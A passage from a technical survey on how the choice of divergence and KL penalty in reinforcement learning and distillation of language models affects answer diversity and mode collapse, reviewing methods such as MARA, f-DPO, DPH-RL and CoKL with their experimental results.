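Zhao and colleagues tried a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL at every position. With equal weights, answers still became much too long. With most of the weight on forward KL, the student kept nearly all of reverse KL's accuracy, and its entropy and answer length remained stable. Forward KL may need the larger weight because its gradients never exceed 1, while those of reverse KL are unbounded and can easily dominate the sum.

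## When the divergence changes the final model

The choice of divergence affects the final model only if training falls short of the target. Models trained with reverse KL or plain reward maximisation often give less varied answers than their base model. This has three possible explanations, and more than one can apply. The model family may not contain the target, in which case the closest policy it does contain depends on the divergence. The family may contain the target, but some answers may nearly disappear during training because of the path it follows or because of sampling noise. Or the target itself may put nearly all its probability on a few answers, so that a policy matching it would also give less varied answers.

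| Explanation | What should restore diversity | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted family | A more flexible model or another divergence | Longer training, less noise |
| Training path or noise | Another starting point, schedule or divergence; larger batches | A more flexible model |
| Concentrated target | Another reward or another β | Another divergence to the same target |

A different divergence can help against both a restricted family and a bad training path, so comparing divergences does not separate these two explanations.

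### Targets with one dominant answer

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target distribution. They start from the simulation described earlier, in which a policy with a separate probability for each outcome covered both peaks under either forward or reverse KL. They regard language models as similarly flexible, so they ask what the policy would look like if training succeeded completely.

For the RLHF objective the answer is the scalar target, p(x) ∝ a(x) exp(r(x)/β). Dividing the probabilities of two answers cancels the partition function, which leaves

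log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) = log(a(x₁)/a(x₂)) + (r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β.

If two answers are equally likely under the base model, their relative probability under the target depends only on the reward gap and β. A gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1 makes the better answer 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.001, the same gap makes it e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ (rounded down to 2.6 × 10⁴³ in the paper). Scores from a reward model nearly always differ a little, so at this β the target puts practically all its probability on one answer, and even a policy that covered the target perfectly would give practically only that answer.

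If two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model at every β. In one simulation, a correct answer that was 15 times as likely as another correct answer before training was still 15 times as likely afterwards. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

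When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two answers are equally likely in the target when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their simulation, the preference switched from the more common answer to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the target, the better answer is more than ten times as likely below β = 0.06 and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01.

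### MARA: equal weight for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward instead of the divergence. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good answer. In each batch it picks as an anchor, z, the good answer that the base model finds most likely. Rewards below the threshold stay the same, and every good answer x receives

r(z) + β (log a(z) − log a(x)).

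Inserting this into the scalar target cancels a(x), so every good answer has the same weight, a(z) exp(r(z)/β), however rare it was in the base model. The change in reward is often tiny. At β = 0.01, an answer that is 15 times less likely than the anchor needs a bonus of 0.027 to match the anchor's weight.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

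The collapse of the ordinary runs does not fit the theory well, though. The two numbers have equal rewards, so the target keeps the base model's ratio, which favours 1. Most runs settled on 1, but the few that settled on 2 cannot have been matching their target, so something in the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

A second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests with a reward model. The table shows the reward from a different reward model on new prompts, the number of functionally different answers among ten, and the average distance in meaning between answers. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to the RLOO algorithm.

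| Method | Reward on new prompts | Different answers out of 10 | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the reward, but the evidence on variety is mixed. The counts of different answers have standard errors of about 0.25, and MARA's answers were still closer in meaning to one another than the base model's.

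The third test was drug design, where a model has 10,000 attempts to find molecules that should bind to a protein and be possible to synthesise. MARA replaced the rewards in REINVENT, an established method, and found about 4% more good molecules at the lower quality threshold and 11% to 12% more at the higher one. These gains depend on a scaling parameter. On one of the two tasks, REINVENT with a different setting of that parameter found 1,488 molecules above the higher threshold, more than MARA found at any setting.

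Equal weight also has a drawback for language models, because it applies to whole texts. If a checker looks only at the final answer, far more long and strange texts pass than sensible ones. MARA's target gives each of them the same weight regardless of its probability under the base model, so it no longer favors fluent texts among those that pass. Training that starts from the base model and stops early would not reach this target, which is probably part of why MARA works.

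### Two meanings of diversity

Kruszewski and colleagues hold the opposite view, that the filtered target is diverse and that diversity is lost by approximating it with the wrong divergence. This target keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. But with equal rewards and a small β, it is almost the same distribution that GX-Chen and colleagues call concentrated. Although the two groups agree on the formula, they disagree partly about what counts as diverse.

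Suppose a base model solves a problem with a common proof 15% of the time, with a rare proof 0.1% of the time, and otherwise fails.

| Distribution | Common proof | Rare proof | Chance that 256 samples include the rare proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Filtered target | 99.3% | 0.7% | 82% |
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |

Kruszewski and colleagues consider the filtered target to preserve diversity because the rare proof becomes easier to find. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition requires all good answers to have a high probability, so the filtered target fails because one proof makes up 99% of the output. Giving all good answers equal weight suits a search for new molecules. Keeping the base model's proportions suits tasks where an answer may be rare for a good reason that the checker does not test.

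GX-Chen and colleagues have also become more careful. In the abstract of their first version, from October 2025, they wrote that coverage depends primarily on β and on the relative scale of rewards and base probabilities, and that common settings tend to give targets with one peak. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they write that the choice of penalty determines both the target's shape and the divergence that training minimises, which makes its role "more nuanced". They now say the target's probability tends to concentrate on "a single high-reward region". The revised wording allows for the divergence to matter too. Both abstracts include equal rewards among the settings that cause concentration, but by the paper's formula, equal rewards do so only if the base model already strongly prefers one answer.

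The Lean experiment supports Kruszewski and colleagues on this point. Every α-DPG run had the same target, so a concentrated target cannot explain why coverage was clearly lower at high α than at low α. Some of the difference may come from the extra weight that low α gives to harder problems, but that is also an effect of the divergence. With graded rewards and a β of 0.001, however, the target alone can explain collapse, and changing the divergence would not help.

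### A family that cannot represent the target

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the problem to approximating the target "with gradient descent within a restricted parametric family". That phrase includes two explanations, the training path and the restricted family. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, by their co-author Marc Dymetman, focuses on the family. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily memorise one correct answer token by token, but must coordinate every choice to spread probability over all correct answers in the right proportions. Earlier work proved that for some simple checkers, no model of the usual kind can match the filtered target.

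Dymetman's example is small enough to compute exactly. The texts are the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy chooses its third token from the second alone, so it cannot check whether that token matches the first. Dymetman maximised the KL-penalised reward by exact gradient ascent, with the policy initialised at the base model's own starting point.

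At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. For small β, its total variation distance from the filtered target settled near 0.67, although another policy in the same family comes within 0.37 of that target.

The restricted family explains the drop from nine correct sequences to three, but not the drop from three to one. A policy in this family that never errs can pair each second token with only one first token, so it can produce at most three sequences. It can still mix 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions, and a mixture in the base model's proportions is just as correct as 000 alone and closer to the base model. That mixture therefore has a higher penalised reward at every β, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

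Dymetman also found that exact gradient descent still collapsed at small β when the policy had access to both earlier tokens, so that the family contained the target. The pull towards correct answers was so strong early in training that it determined where the policy ended up. Such a collapse need not be permanent, since in the ablation by Go and colleagues with a reachable target, entropy under reverse KL fell but later recovered.

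Changing the divergence in the restricted family does not give a good policy either. The best policy under forward KL covers the correct sequences but is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. Its forward KL is still 1.02, and the error term accounts for log(1/0.39), or 0.94, of that. A policy in this family can be accurate or varied, but not both. Large language models are much more flexible, and nobody has measured how much of their collapse comes from limited flexibility.

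### How training amplifies small differences

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising the average reward causes collapse even with perfect exploration and no noise. They study a policy with one logit per outcome that follows the exact gradient. If πᵢ is the probability of outcome i and Aᵢ is its reward minus the average reward, then

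d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ.

For correct answers with equal rewards, this is the uneven growth described earlier for β = 0, in which the more common answer grows faster. If two correct answers start at 2% and 1% of the output, and all wrong answers count as one outcome, solving the equations gives the following ratios.

| Share of output that is correct | Ratio of the two correct answers |
|---|---|
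| 3% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 16 to 1 |
| 99% | 50 to 1 |

The drift slows as wrong answers become rare, but by then most of the damage is done.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective itself. This is true when rewards differ, because the optimum is then a single best outcome. When rewards are equal, the collapse comes from the training path, which follows the gradient in the logits. An update that changed each log-probability by A, without the factor π, would keep the ratio at 2 to 1. The theorem does not cover training with a KL penalty, which gives the optimum a definite ratio.

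Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. This is the DPG rule, P(x)/π(x), with the reward as the target score, so it minimises forward KL to a target in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Without a KL penalty, this target doesn't depend on the base model, so outcomes with equal rewards get equal probability, as in MARA.

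Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions that each trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the method depends on recognising when two texts express the same solution, which is easy in these puzzles but hard in open-ended writing. It also needs enough samples per group. With 4 instead of 16, the share of causal graphs fell to 17.6%, little better than GRPO.

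### Noise that accumulates

Answers can also disappear when the expected update favours none of them over the others. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with binary rewards, an ideal update that raises the average reward while staying close to the current policy preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. Real updates depend on samples, so they deviate randomly from this ideal.

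Suppose two correct answers each have a probability of 50%, and a noisy update changes their probabilities to 60% and 40%, with either answer equally likely to gain. Each answer's expected probability is still 50%, but the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. Many such steps make one answer dominant, much as chance can eliminate a gene from a small population.

The theorem on this effect covers a simple case in which every sample receives a reward of 1, and it assumes that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update. Huang and colleagues use experiments to extend the idea to reinforcement learning. Models trained with a subtracted baseline, which reduces noise, consistently lost less entropy than models trained the same way without one. Noise would also explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 task settled on the number that was less likely under the base model.

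Entropy can also fall without a loss of useful variety. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones, so a model's total entropy falls when it makes fewer mistakes. If correct answers have an entropy of 50 and wrong ones 200, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% lowers the total from about 155 to about 80, even if the proportions among correct answers stay the same. Entropy among correct answers, or pass@k at large k, is a better measure of useful variety.

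Their remedy, conditional KL, penalises only changes in those proportions. For each correct answer it computes log(π/a), subtracts the average over the correct answers in the group, and penalises the remainder. Wrong answers are exempt, so training can reduce their probability without penalty. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics for 20 epochs. Conditional KL preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and reached higher accuracy. With no penalty, accuracy was higher on problems like those in training, but pass@k collapsed on much harder ones.

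### Raising α during training

Kruszewski and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effect of the training path from that of the restricted family. They would start training with a low α, which favours coverage, and gradually raise it to a high value, which favours precision. The final objective, and therefore the optimum, is the same as in a run with high α throughout. If the family determines the outcome, both runs should end with the same coverage. If the run with rising α keeps more, the path matters.

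The comparison is fair only if both runs have time to settle. A run that spends only its last few updates at high α may keep more coverage simply because the collapse is unfinished. A flat training curve would not prove that a run had settled, because reverse KL restores neglected answers slowly. The two models should also have similar precision, since less precise models in the Lean experiment usually had more coverage. The comparison also needs several random seeds, because the coverage figures in that experiment were noisy.

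Equal coverage would not fully establish that the family is the cause. Noise during the final phase at high α could erode any coverage the early phase had preserved, leaving both runs equally narrow. Repeating the experiment with larger batches would help distinguish these explanations.

Kruszewski and colleagues left the test for future work. The distillation method *SEAD* (2026) similarly lowers the weight of forward KL from 0.8 to 0 during training, so that reverse KL replaces it. But it applies this schedule only to tokens where the teacher and student are both uncertain, and combines it with a curriculum of prompts. An improvement from the whole method would therefore not show whether the order of the divergences matters.

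### Forgetting under the two KLs

Reverse KL does not always lose more. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) simulated a model learning a new task, with one Gaussian peak for its old skills and another for the new task. They trained the policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

| Starting policy | Loss under forward KL | Loss under reverse KL |
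|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two peaks | 0.12 | Close to 0 |

A policy with one peak has to move or stretch it to cover the new task, and forward KL then keeps slightly more of the old skills, as the usual intuition suggests. A policy with two peaks can move the second to the new task and leave the first in place. This happened under reverse KL, while under forward KL probability moved from the old peak to the new one.

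Much of this difference comes from the training data. The forward KL samples came only from the new peak, as in supervised fine-tuning on a new task, so the model was not penalised for losing the old one. The targets in f-DPG include every output of the base model that passes the checker, so forward KL to such a target would penalise losing the old peak.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured how much accuracy it lost on other tasks. GRPO lost less accuracy than supervised training while learning the new task about as well or better. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main reason GRPO lost less.

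The decisive factor was training on text generated by the current model. Supervised training on correct answers from the initial model still caused considerable forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially. These experiments measure the loss of other skills, not coverage, which is the range of answers a model gives to the same prompt. A model trained with reverse KL can therefore keep its other skills and still give less varied answers on the task it was trained on.

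## Using an f-divergence as a penalty for leaving the base model

In f-DPG, the divergence measures how far the policy is from a target. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses a divergence differently, as a penalty that keeps the policy near the base model while it pursues a reward:

J(π) = E_π[R(x)] − β D_f(π‖a).

The base model a now replaces the target p, so the reverse KL penalty is KL(π‖a) and the forward KL penalty is KL(a‖π). The choice of f now changes the best policy, even for a perfectly flexible model trained without noise, whereas every f-divergence from a fixed target p has its minimum at π = p.

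The theorem behind f-DPG also gives the gradient of the penalty if we replace p with a:

∇J = E_π[ (R(x) − β f′(π(x)/a(x))) ∇log π(x) ].

Each sampled text thus receives the reward R − βf′(π/a). Under reverse KL, this is the usual RLHF reward, R − β log(π/a), apart from a constant. Under forward KL, it is R + βa/π. Neither reward requires a partition function, because the trainer can compute both π and a.

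At the optimum, moving probability from one text to another cannot raise J. All texts that the policy produces must therefore have the same value of R − βf′(π/a), which we can call Λ. Solving for π gives

π(x) = a(x) · (f′)⁻¹((R(x) − Λ)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′, and Λ takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

### The best policy under each penalty

For reverse KL, this formula gives the scalar target, a(x) exp(R(x)/β), divided by its sum. For forward KL, GX-Chen and colleagues derive

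π(x) = β a(x)/(Λ − R(x)),

with Λ above the highest reward. There is no general formula for Λ, but a binary search finds it quickly.

Suppose the base model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The table shows the optimal probabilities of the answers in the same order. JS includes its factor of ½.

| Penalty | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
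| Reverse KL | 0.21, 0.53, 0.26 | 0.0002, 0.29, 0.71 | 2 × 10⁻⁴³, 6 × 10⁻⁹, 1.00 |
| Forward KL | 0.26, 0.42, 0.32 | 0.059, 0.14, 0.80 | 0.006, 0.015, 0.98 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.01, 0.20, 0.79 | 10⁻⁹, 0.005, 0.995 | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁸, 10⁻¹⁸, 1.00 |
| Total variation | 0, 0.30, 0.70 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

As β falls, the weaker answers lose probability exponentially under reverse KL but only in proportion to β under forward KL. The forward KL optimum leaves every answer at least a share β/(β + g) of its base probability, where g is the gap between its reward and the highest one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this share is at least 9%. The bound applies to bad answers too, so the worthless first answer keeps 5.9% of the output, compared with 0.02% under reverse KL.

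With a JS penalty, the probability of low-reward texts also falls exponentially as reward decreases, because JS's f′ behaves like a logarithm when π/a is small. The penalty looks especially weak in the table because JS is only a quarter as large as either KL near the base model.

The slope of total variation always lies between −½ and ½, so moving probability from one text to another raises the penalty by at most β times the amount moved, however far the policy has already moved. If the best answer's reward is more than β above another answer's, it is best to move all of the other answer's probability to the best one. If the gap is smaller than β, it is best to move none. At β = 0.5, the first answer therefore disappears, while the second keeps exactly its base probability. The slopes of the other three penalties fall to minus infinity as π approaches zero, so these penalties never remove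 a text completely.

Two texts with equal rewards have the same ratio π/a under every penalty in the table except total variation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the choice among the other three therefore affects how often the optimal policy passes but not the proportions among its correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the pass rates for both KLs. If the base model passes 30% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy passes 99.99% of the time under reverse KL and 93.2% under forward KL. If one of these three penalties preserves more variety among correct answers in an experiment with such rewards, the cause must be the training path, sampling noise or a restricted model family.

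### Why a forward KL penalty is not forward KL training

DPG minimises forward KL to a target, so it keeps pushing up texts that the policy neglects. A forward KL penalty might seem to do the same for its own optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues state that its gradient is not a forward KL gradient to any fixed target. Writing the gradient as a sum shows why:

∇J = Σ (R(x)π(x) + βa(x)) ∇log π(x).

Descending the forward KL to a target h gives Σ h(x) ∇log π(x). Since Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) is zero, we can add any multiple of π to the bracket, and the two gradients then match, up to the factor β, if

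h(x) = a(x) + (R(x) − R̄) π(x)/β,

where R̄ is the policy's average reward. This h sums to 1, but it changes whenever the policy does, and it can be negative for low-reward texts. In the example with β = 0.1, the best answer should end up with 80% of the output. If the policy has almost stopped producing it, h is only about 0.1, its base probability. The penalty would bring the answer back to that level, and the reward would then have to raise it further.

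Reverse KL has no such complication, because the scalar target stays fixed during training.

### Estimators that change the divergence

The penalty that a trainer names is not always the one that the software applies. Trainers usually estimate KL(π‖a) from sampled texts with one of three formulas that John Schulman popularised:

- k1 = log(π/a)
- k2 = ½ (log(π/a))²
- k3 = log(π/a) + a/π − 1

The k1 and k3 estimates have the right average value but give the wrong gradient when the trainer adds them to the loss and lets the software differentiate them. The trainer can instead treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward. The table shows which quantity the expected update reduces in each case when a whole text is treated as one choice.

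| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | KL(π‖a), as intended | Nothing, only noise |
| k2 | Not an f-divergence | KL(π‖a), as intended |
| k3 | KL(π‖a) − KL(a‖π) | KL(a‖π) |

GRPO popularised putting k3 in the loss, so many experiments described as using a reverse KL penalty have used forward KL. Tang and Munos, who call KL(a‖π) the "reverse" KL, confirmed in a small simulation that training with k3 in the loss converges to βa/(Λ − R), not to the exponential optimum. They also point out that the whole penalty comes from the term a/π − 1, which was added only to reduce noise. Doubling that term doubles the strength of the penalty but leaves the average estimate unchanged.

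Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse, because k3 is positive whenever π differs from a and therefore also penalises texts that the policy produces too rarely. If the policy produces a text at one hundredth of its base probability, k3 is 94, and the penalty makes the text even rarer.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs were unstable and the others resembled training without a penalty. The other two versions were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen,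 and 16% and 4% for Llama.

Shah and colleagues conclude that trainers should use unbiased gradients of the reverse KL. However, putting the k3 estimator in the loss gives a valid gradient of the token-level forward KL on the policy's own texts, so their experiment also compares the two divergences. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy, but the same β does not make the two penalties equally strong, and the experiment did not measure coverage.

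*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports similar problems in models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. In these models, using k3 in the loss caused sudden jumps in the gradient and using k1 let the policy drift, but training with k2 was stable. Software can also report the value of k3 while using the gradient of k2.

### f-DPO: the penalty in a loss on preference pairs

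Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need to estimate the KL from samples during training. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extended DPO from reverse KL to other penalties and called the result f-DPO.

The method reads the formula for the optimum backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

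R(y) = β f′(π(y)/a(y)) + Λ.

Under the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, people choose y_w with probability σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Λ is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β f′(π(y_w)/a(y_w)) − β f′(π(y_l)/a(y_l)) ).

This works only if f′ is invertible, so that each reward corresponds to one ratio π/a. For total variation, f′ takes only the values ½ and −½, so the difference in the loss can only be β, 0 or −β, and small changes to the policy usually don't change it.

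Wang and colleagues also require that f′ have no finite value at zero. The chi-squared penalty, with f(t) = (t − 1)², has an invertible f′ but fails this condition because f′(0) = −2. The optimal policy under this penalty can give a low-reward answer zero probability, so the ratio no longer shows how low the reward was. Forward KL, reverse KL, the alpha-divergences between them, and JS meet both conditions.

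In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They number the alpha-divergences in the opposite direction, so the table converts their α values to the convention in which α = 1 is reverse KL. Distinct-2 is the share of distinct word pairs in the generated answers.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
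|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Reverse KL agreed best with human preferences and gave the least varied answers, and forward KL did the opposite. Part of this trade-off may reflect how far each loss moves the model from the base model. A reward difference of 5 makes the loss almost zero. At β = 0.1, the forward KL model reaches that difference by making the rejected answer 51 times less likely, while under reverse KL the relative probability of the two answers has to change by a factor of e⁵⁰. The forward KL model can therefore stop much closer to the base model, where its answers are more varied. The JS loss treats rejected answers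 almost as reverse KL does, which fits its similar results. A fairer comparison would tune β separately for each divergence.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared f-DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. f-DPO achieved more reward at the same divergence from the base model. PPO was unstable with forward KL or JS in the reward, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of these penalties. However, their printed formula subtracts βf(π/a) from the reward instead of βf′(π/a). For forward KL, this adds β log(π/a), which rewards the policy for leaving the base model. If the code matched the formula, this difference alone could explain the instability.

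### DPH-RL: rehearsing correct answers

The base model is easy to sample from, unlike a target distribution. A trainer can store some of the model's answers before training and use them to compute the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this in DPH-RL, short for "diversity-preserving hybrid" reinforcement learning.

The base model answers each training problem eight times. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for Qwen models) form the easy set, and the rest form the hard set. To reduce selection bias, the base model answers each easy problem once more, and the problem stays in the easy set only if that answer is correct. The policy then trains on rewards alone for hard problems, and on the divergence loss alone, computed on a stored correct answer, for easy ones.

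With forward KL, this penalty is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the easy problems, so it again fits the model to the binary target. Li and colleagues describe this version as experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old data.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL on problems from the BIRD dataset. The table also shows results on Spider, a second SQL dataset, and the average pass@k on six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. "Greedy" is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. All figures are percentages.

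| Method | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
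| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, DPH-RL has little advantage in coverage over the ordinary reverse KL penalty, and all the trained models in the table score below the base model at pass@16. Its advantage is larger on Spider and mathematics, so the method mainly prevents the loss of abilities outside the training data.

Li and colleagues also trained two models on mathematics. For Llama, average pass@k fell from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO and 49.6% with a reverse KL penalty, but only to 54.4% with DPH-RL using forward KL and 54.2% using JS. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with JS. They then applied the method to a 32-billion-parameter SQL model and report higher greedy accuracy on BIRD than all open-source models at the time.

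These comparisons change more than the divergence. Unlike the reverse KL baseline, DPH-RL trains on stored answers, discards the wrong ones and exempts hard problems from the penalty. A reverse KL penalty applied only to correct answers on easy problems would help separate these factors.

The alpha-divergence runs partly test whether forward KL is necessary, because they use the same method with a divergence closer to reverse KL. On mathematics, DPH-RL with forward KL gains 8.6 points over GRPO and the run with α = 0.8 gains 5.5, so most of the gain doesn't require forward KL. On Spider, the α = 0.8 run has no more coverage than GRPO, so the choice of divergence seems to matter there.

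With JS throughout, pass@16 on BIRD also varied from 72.4% to 76.6% depending on which problems were in the easy set used for rehearsal. Pass@16 was highest when every problem was used for both rehearsal and reward training, but greedy accuracy then fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

The divergence also determines how strongly the model rehearses each answer. Forward KL always pushes up a stored answer's probability with the same strength. Under the JS formula as printed, the push is zero while the policy still gives the answer its base probability. It peaks at about an eighth of the forward KL push when that probability has fallen by about 70%, then approaches zero as the probability does. JS can therefore slow the loss of an answer but can do little to reverse it. Its good results suggest that gentle rehearsal from the start of training may be enough.

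### Reverse KL ahead on mathematics

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They include the log-ratios of all later tokens in each token's penalty, which Tang and Munos had shown is needed for the gradient of whole-text KL. They add this penalty after GRPO has normalised the rewards. With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √q instead of the pass rate q. Subtracting the KL penalty before normalisation would change the objective, and training collapsed for all three model sizes when they tried it.

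Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL penalties on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With k3-type estimators, pass@16 averaged over six mathematics benchmarks was 52.4% with reverse KL, 47.8% with forward KL and 49.5% without a penalty. Forward KL's lower score is notable because pass@16 should reward variety. They suggest that forward KL kept the entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

Yao and colleagues use forward KL differently from DPH-RL. They compare the models token by token on the policy's own texts, so the penalty never covers correct answers that the policy has stopped producing. They also apply it to every problem, including those the base model usually gets wrong. The two studies therefore disagree less about forward KL than their main results suggest, and Yao and colleagues' comparison covers only one small model.

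It is also unclear whether including the later log-ratios helps. Replacing an ordinary KL loss with the full method raised average pass@16 from 61.8% to 72.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 68.3% to 66.6% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Zhang and Ba argue for leaving these terms out when models reason at length, because early tokens would otherwise receive penalties for everything that follows. Their method improved on GRPO, but it also replaced the fixed base model with a moving average of the policy, so the improvement may not have come from leaving out the terms.

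### CoKL: preserving only the correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* separates filtering from the choice of divergence more directly. It starts by splitting the forward KL penalty into three parts:

KL(a‖π) = KL(pass rate of a‖pass rate of π) + Z KL(a⁺‖π⁺) + (1 − Z) KL(a⁻‖π⁻).

Here Z is the base model's pass rate, and the superscripts + and − restrict each model's distribution to correct or incorrect answers. The first part discourages the policy from passing more often, and the third preserves the base model's mistakes. The proposed CoKL penalty keeps only KL(a⁺‖π⁺). Like the conditional KL of Huang and colleagues, it preserves the proportions among correct answers, but it uses forward KL and answers sampled from the base model.

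In the main experiment, Qwen3 models were trained first on mathematics and then on general chat, with a penalty during chat training for leaving the mathematics-trained model. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means that the model kept all its mathematical skill, and 0 means that it lost as much as it did without a penalty. For chat, 100 is the score reached without a penalty, and 0 is the score before chat training.

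| Penalty | Mathematics: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Chat: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all answers | 68 | 26 | −340 | 85 | 102 | 78 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 | 73 | 45 | 93 | 98 | 102 |
| Reverse KL, correct answers | 48 | 5 | 4 | 87 | 102 | 89 |
| Forward KL, correct answers | 74 | 73 | 43 | 95 | 98 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 | 101 | 101 | 104 |

The score of −340 probably exaggerates the damage, because the scale magnifies differences when the unpenalised model loses little. But forward KL retains more than reverse KL in every comparison. Discarding wrong answers changes the forward KL results by less than 3 points. CoKL's advantage over the other two forward KL penalties is also small and comes mostly from better chat scores.

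The paper tests JS only in a small simulation with several correct answers per problem, where it compares JS with both KLs and CoKL. Training used exact gradients, and at similar accuracy CoKL preserved more of the correct answers than the other methods. The full penalties have optima with the same proportions among correct answers, so they must have lost more of these answers because of the simulated model's shared parameters or the path of training.

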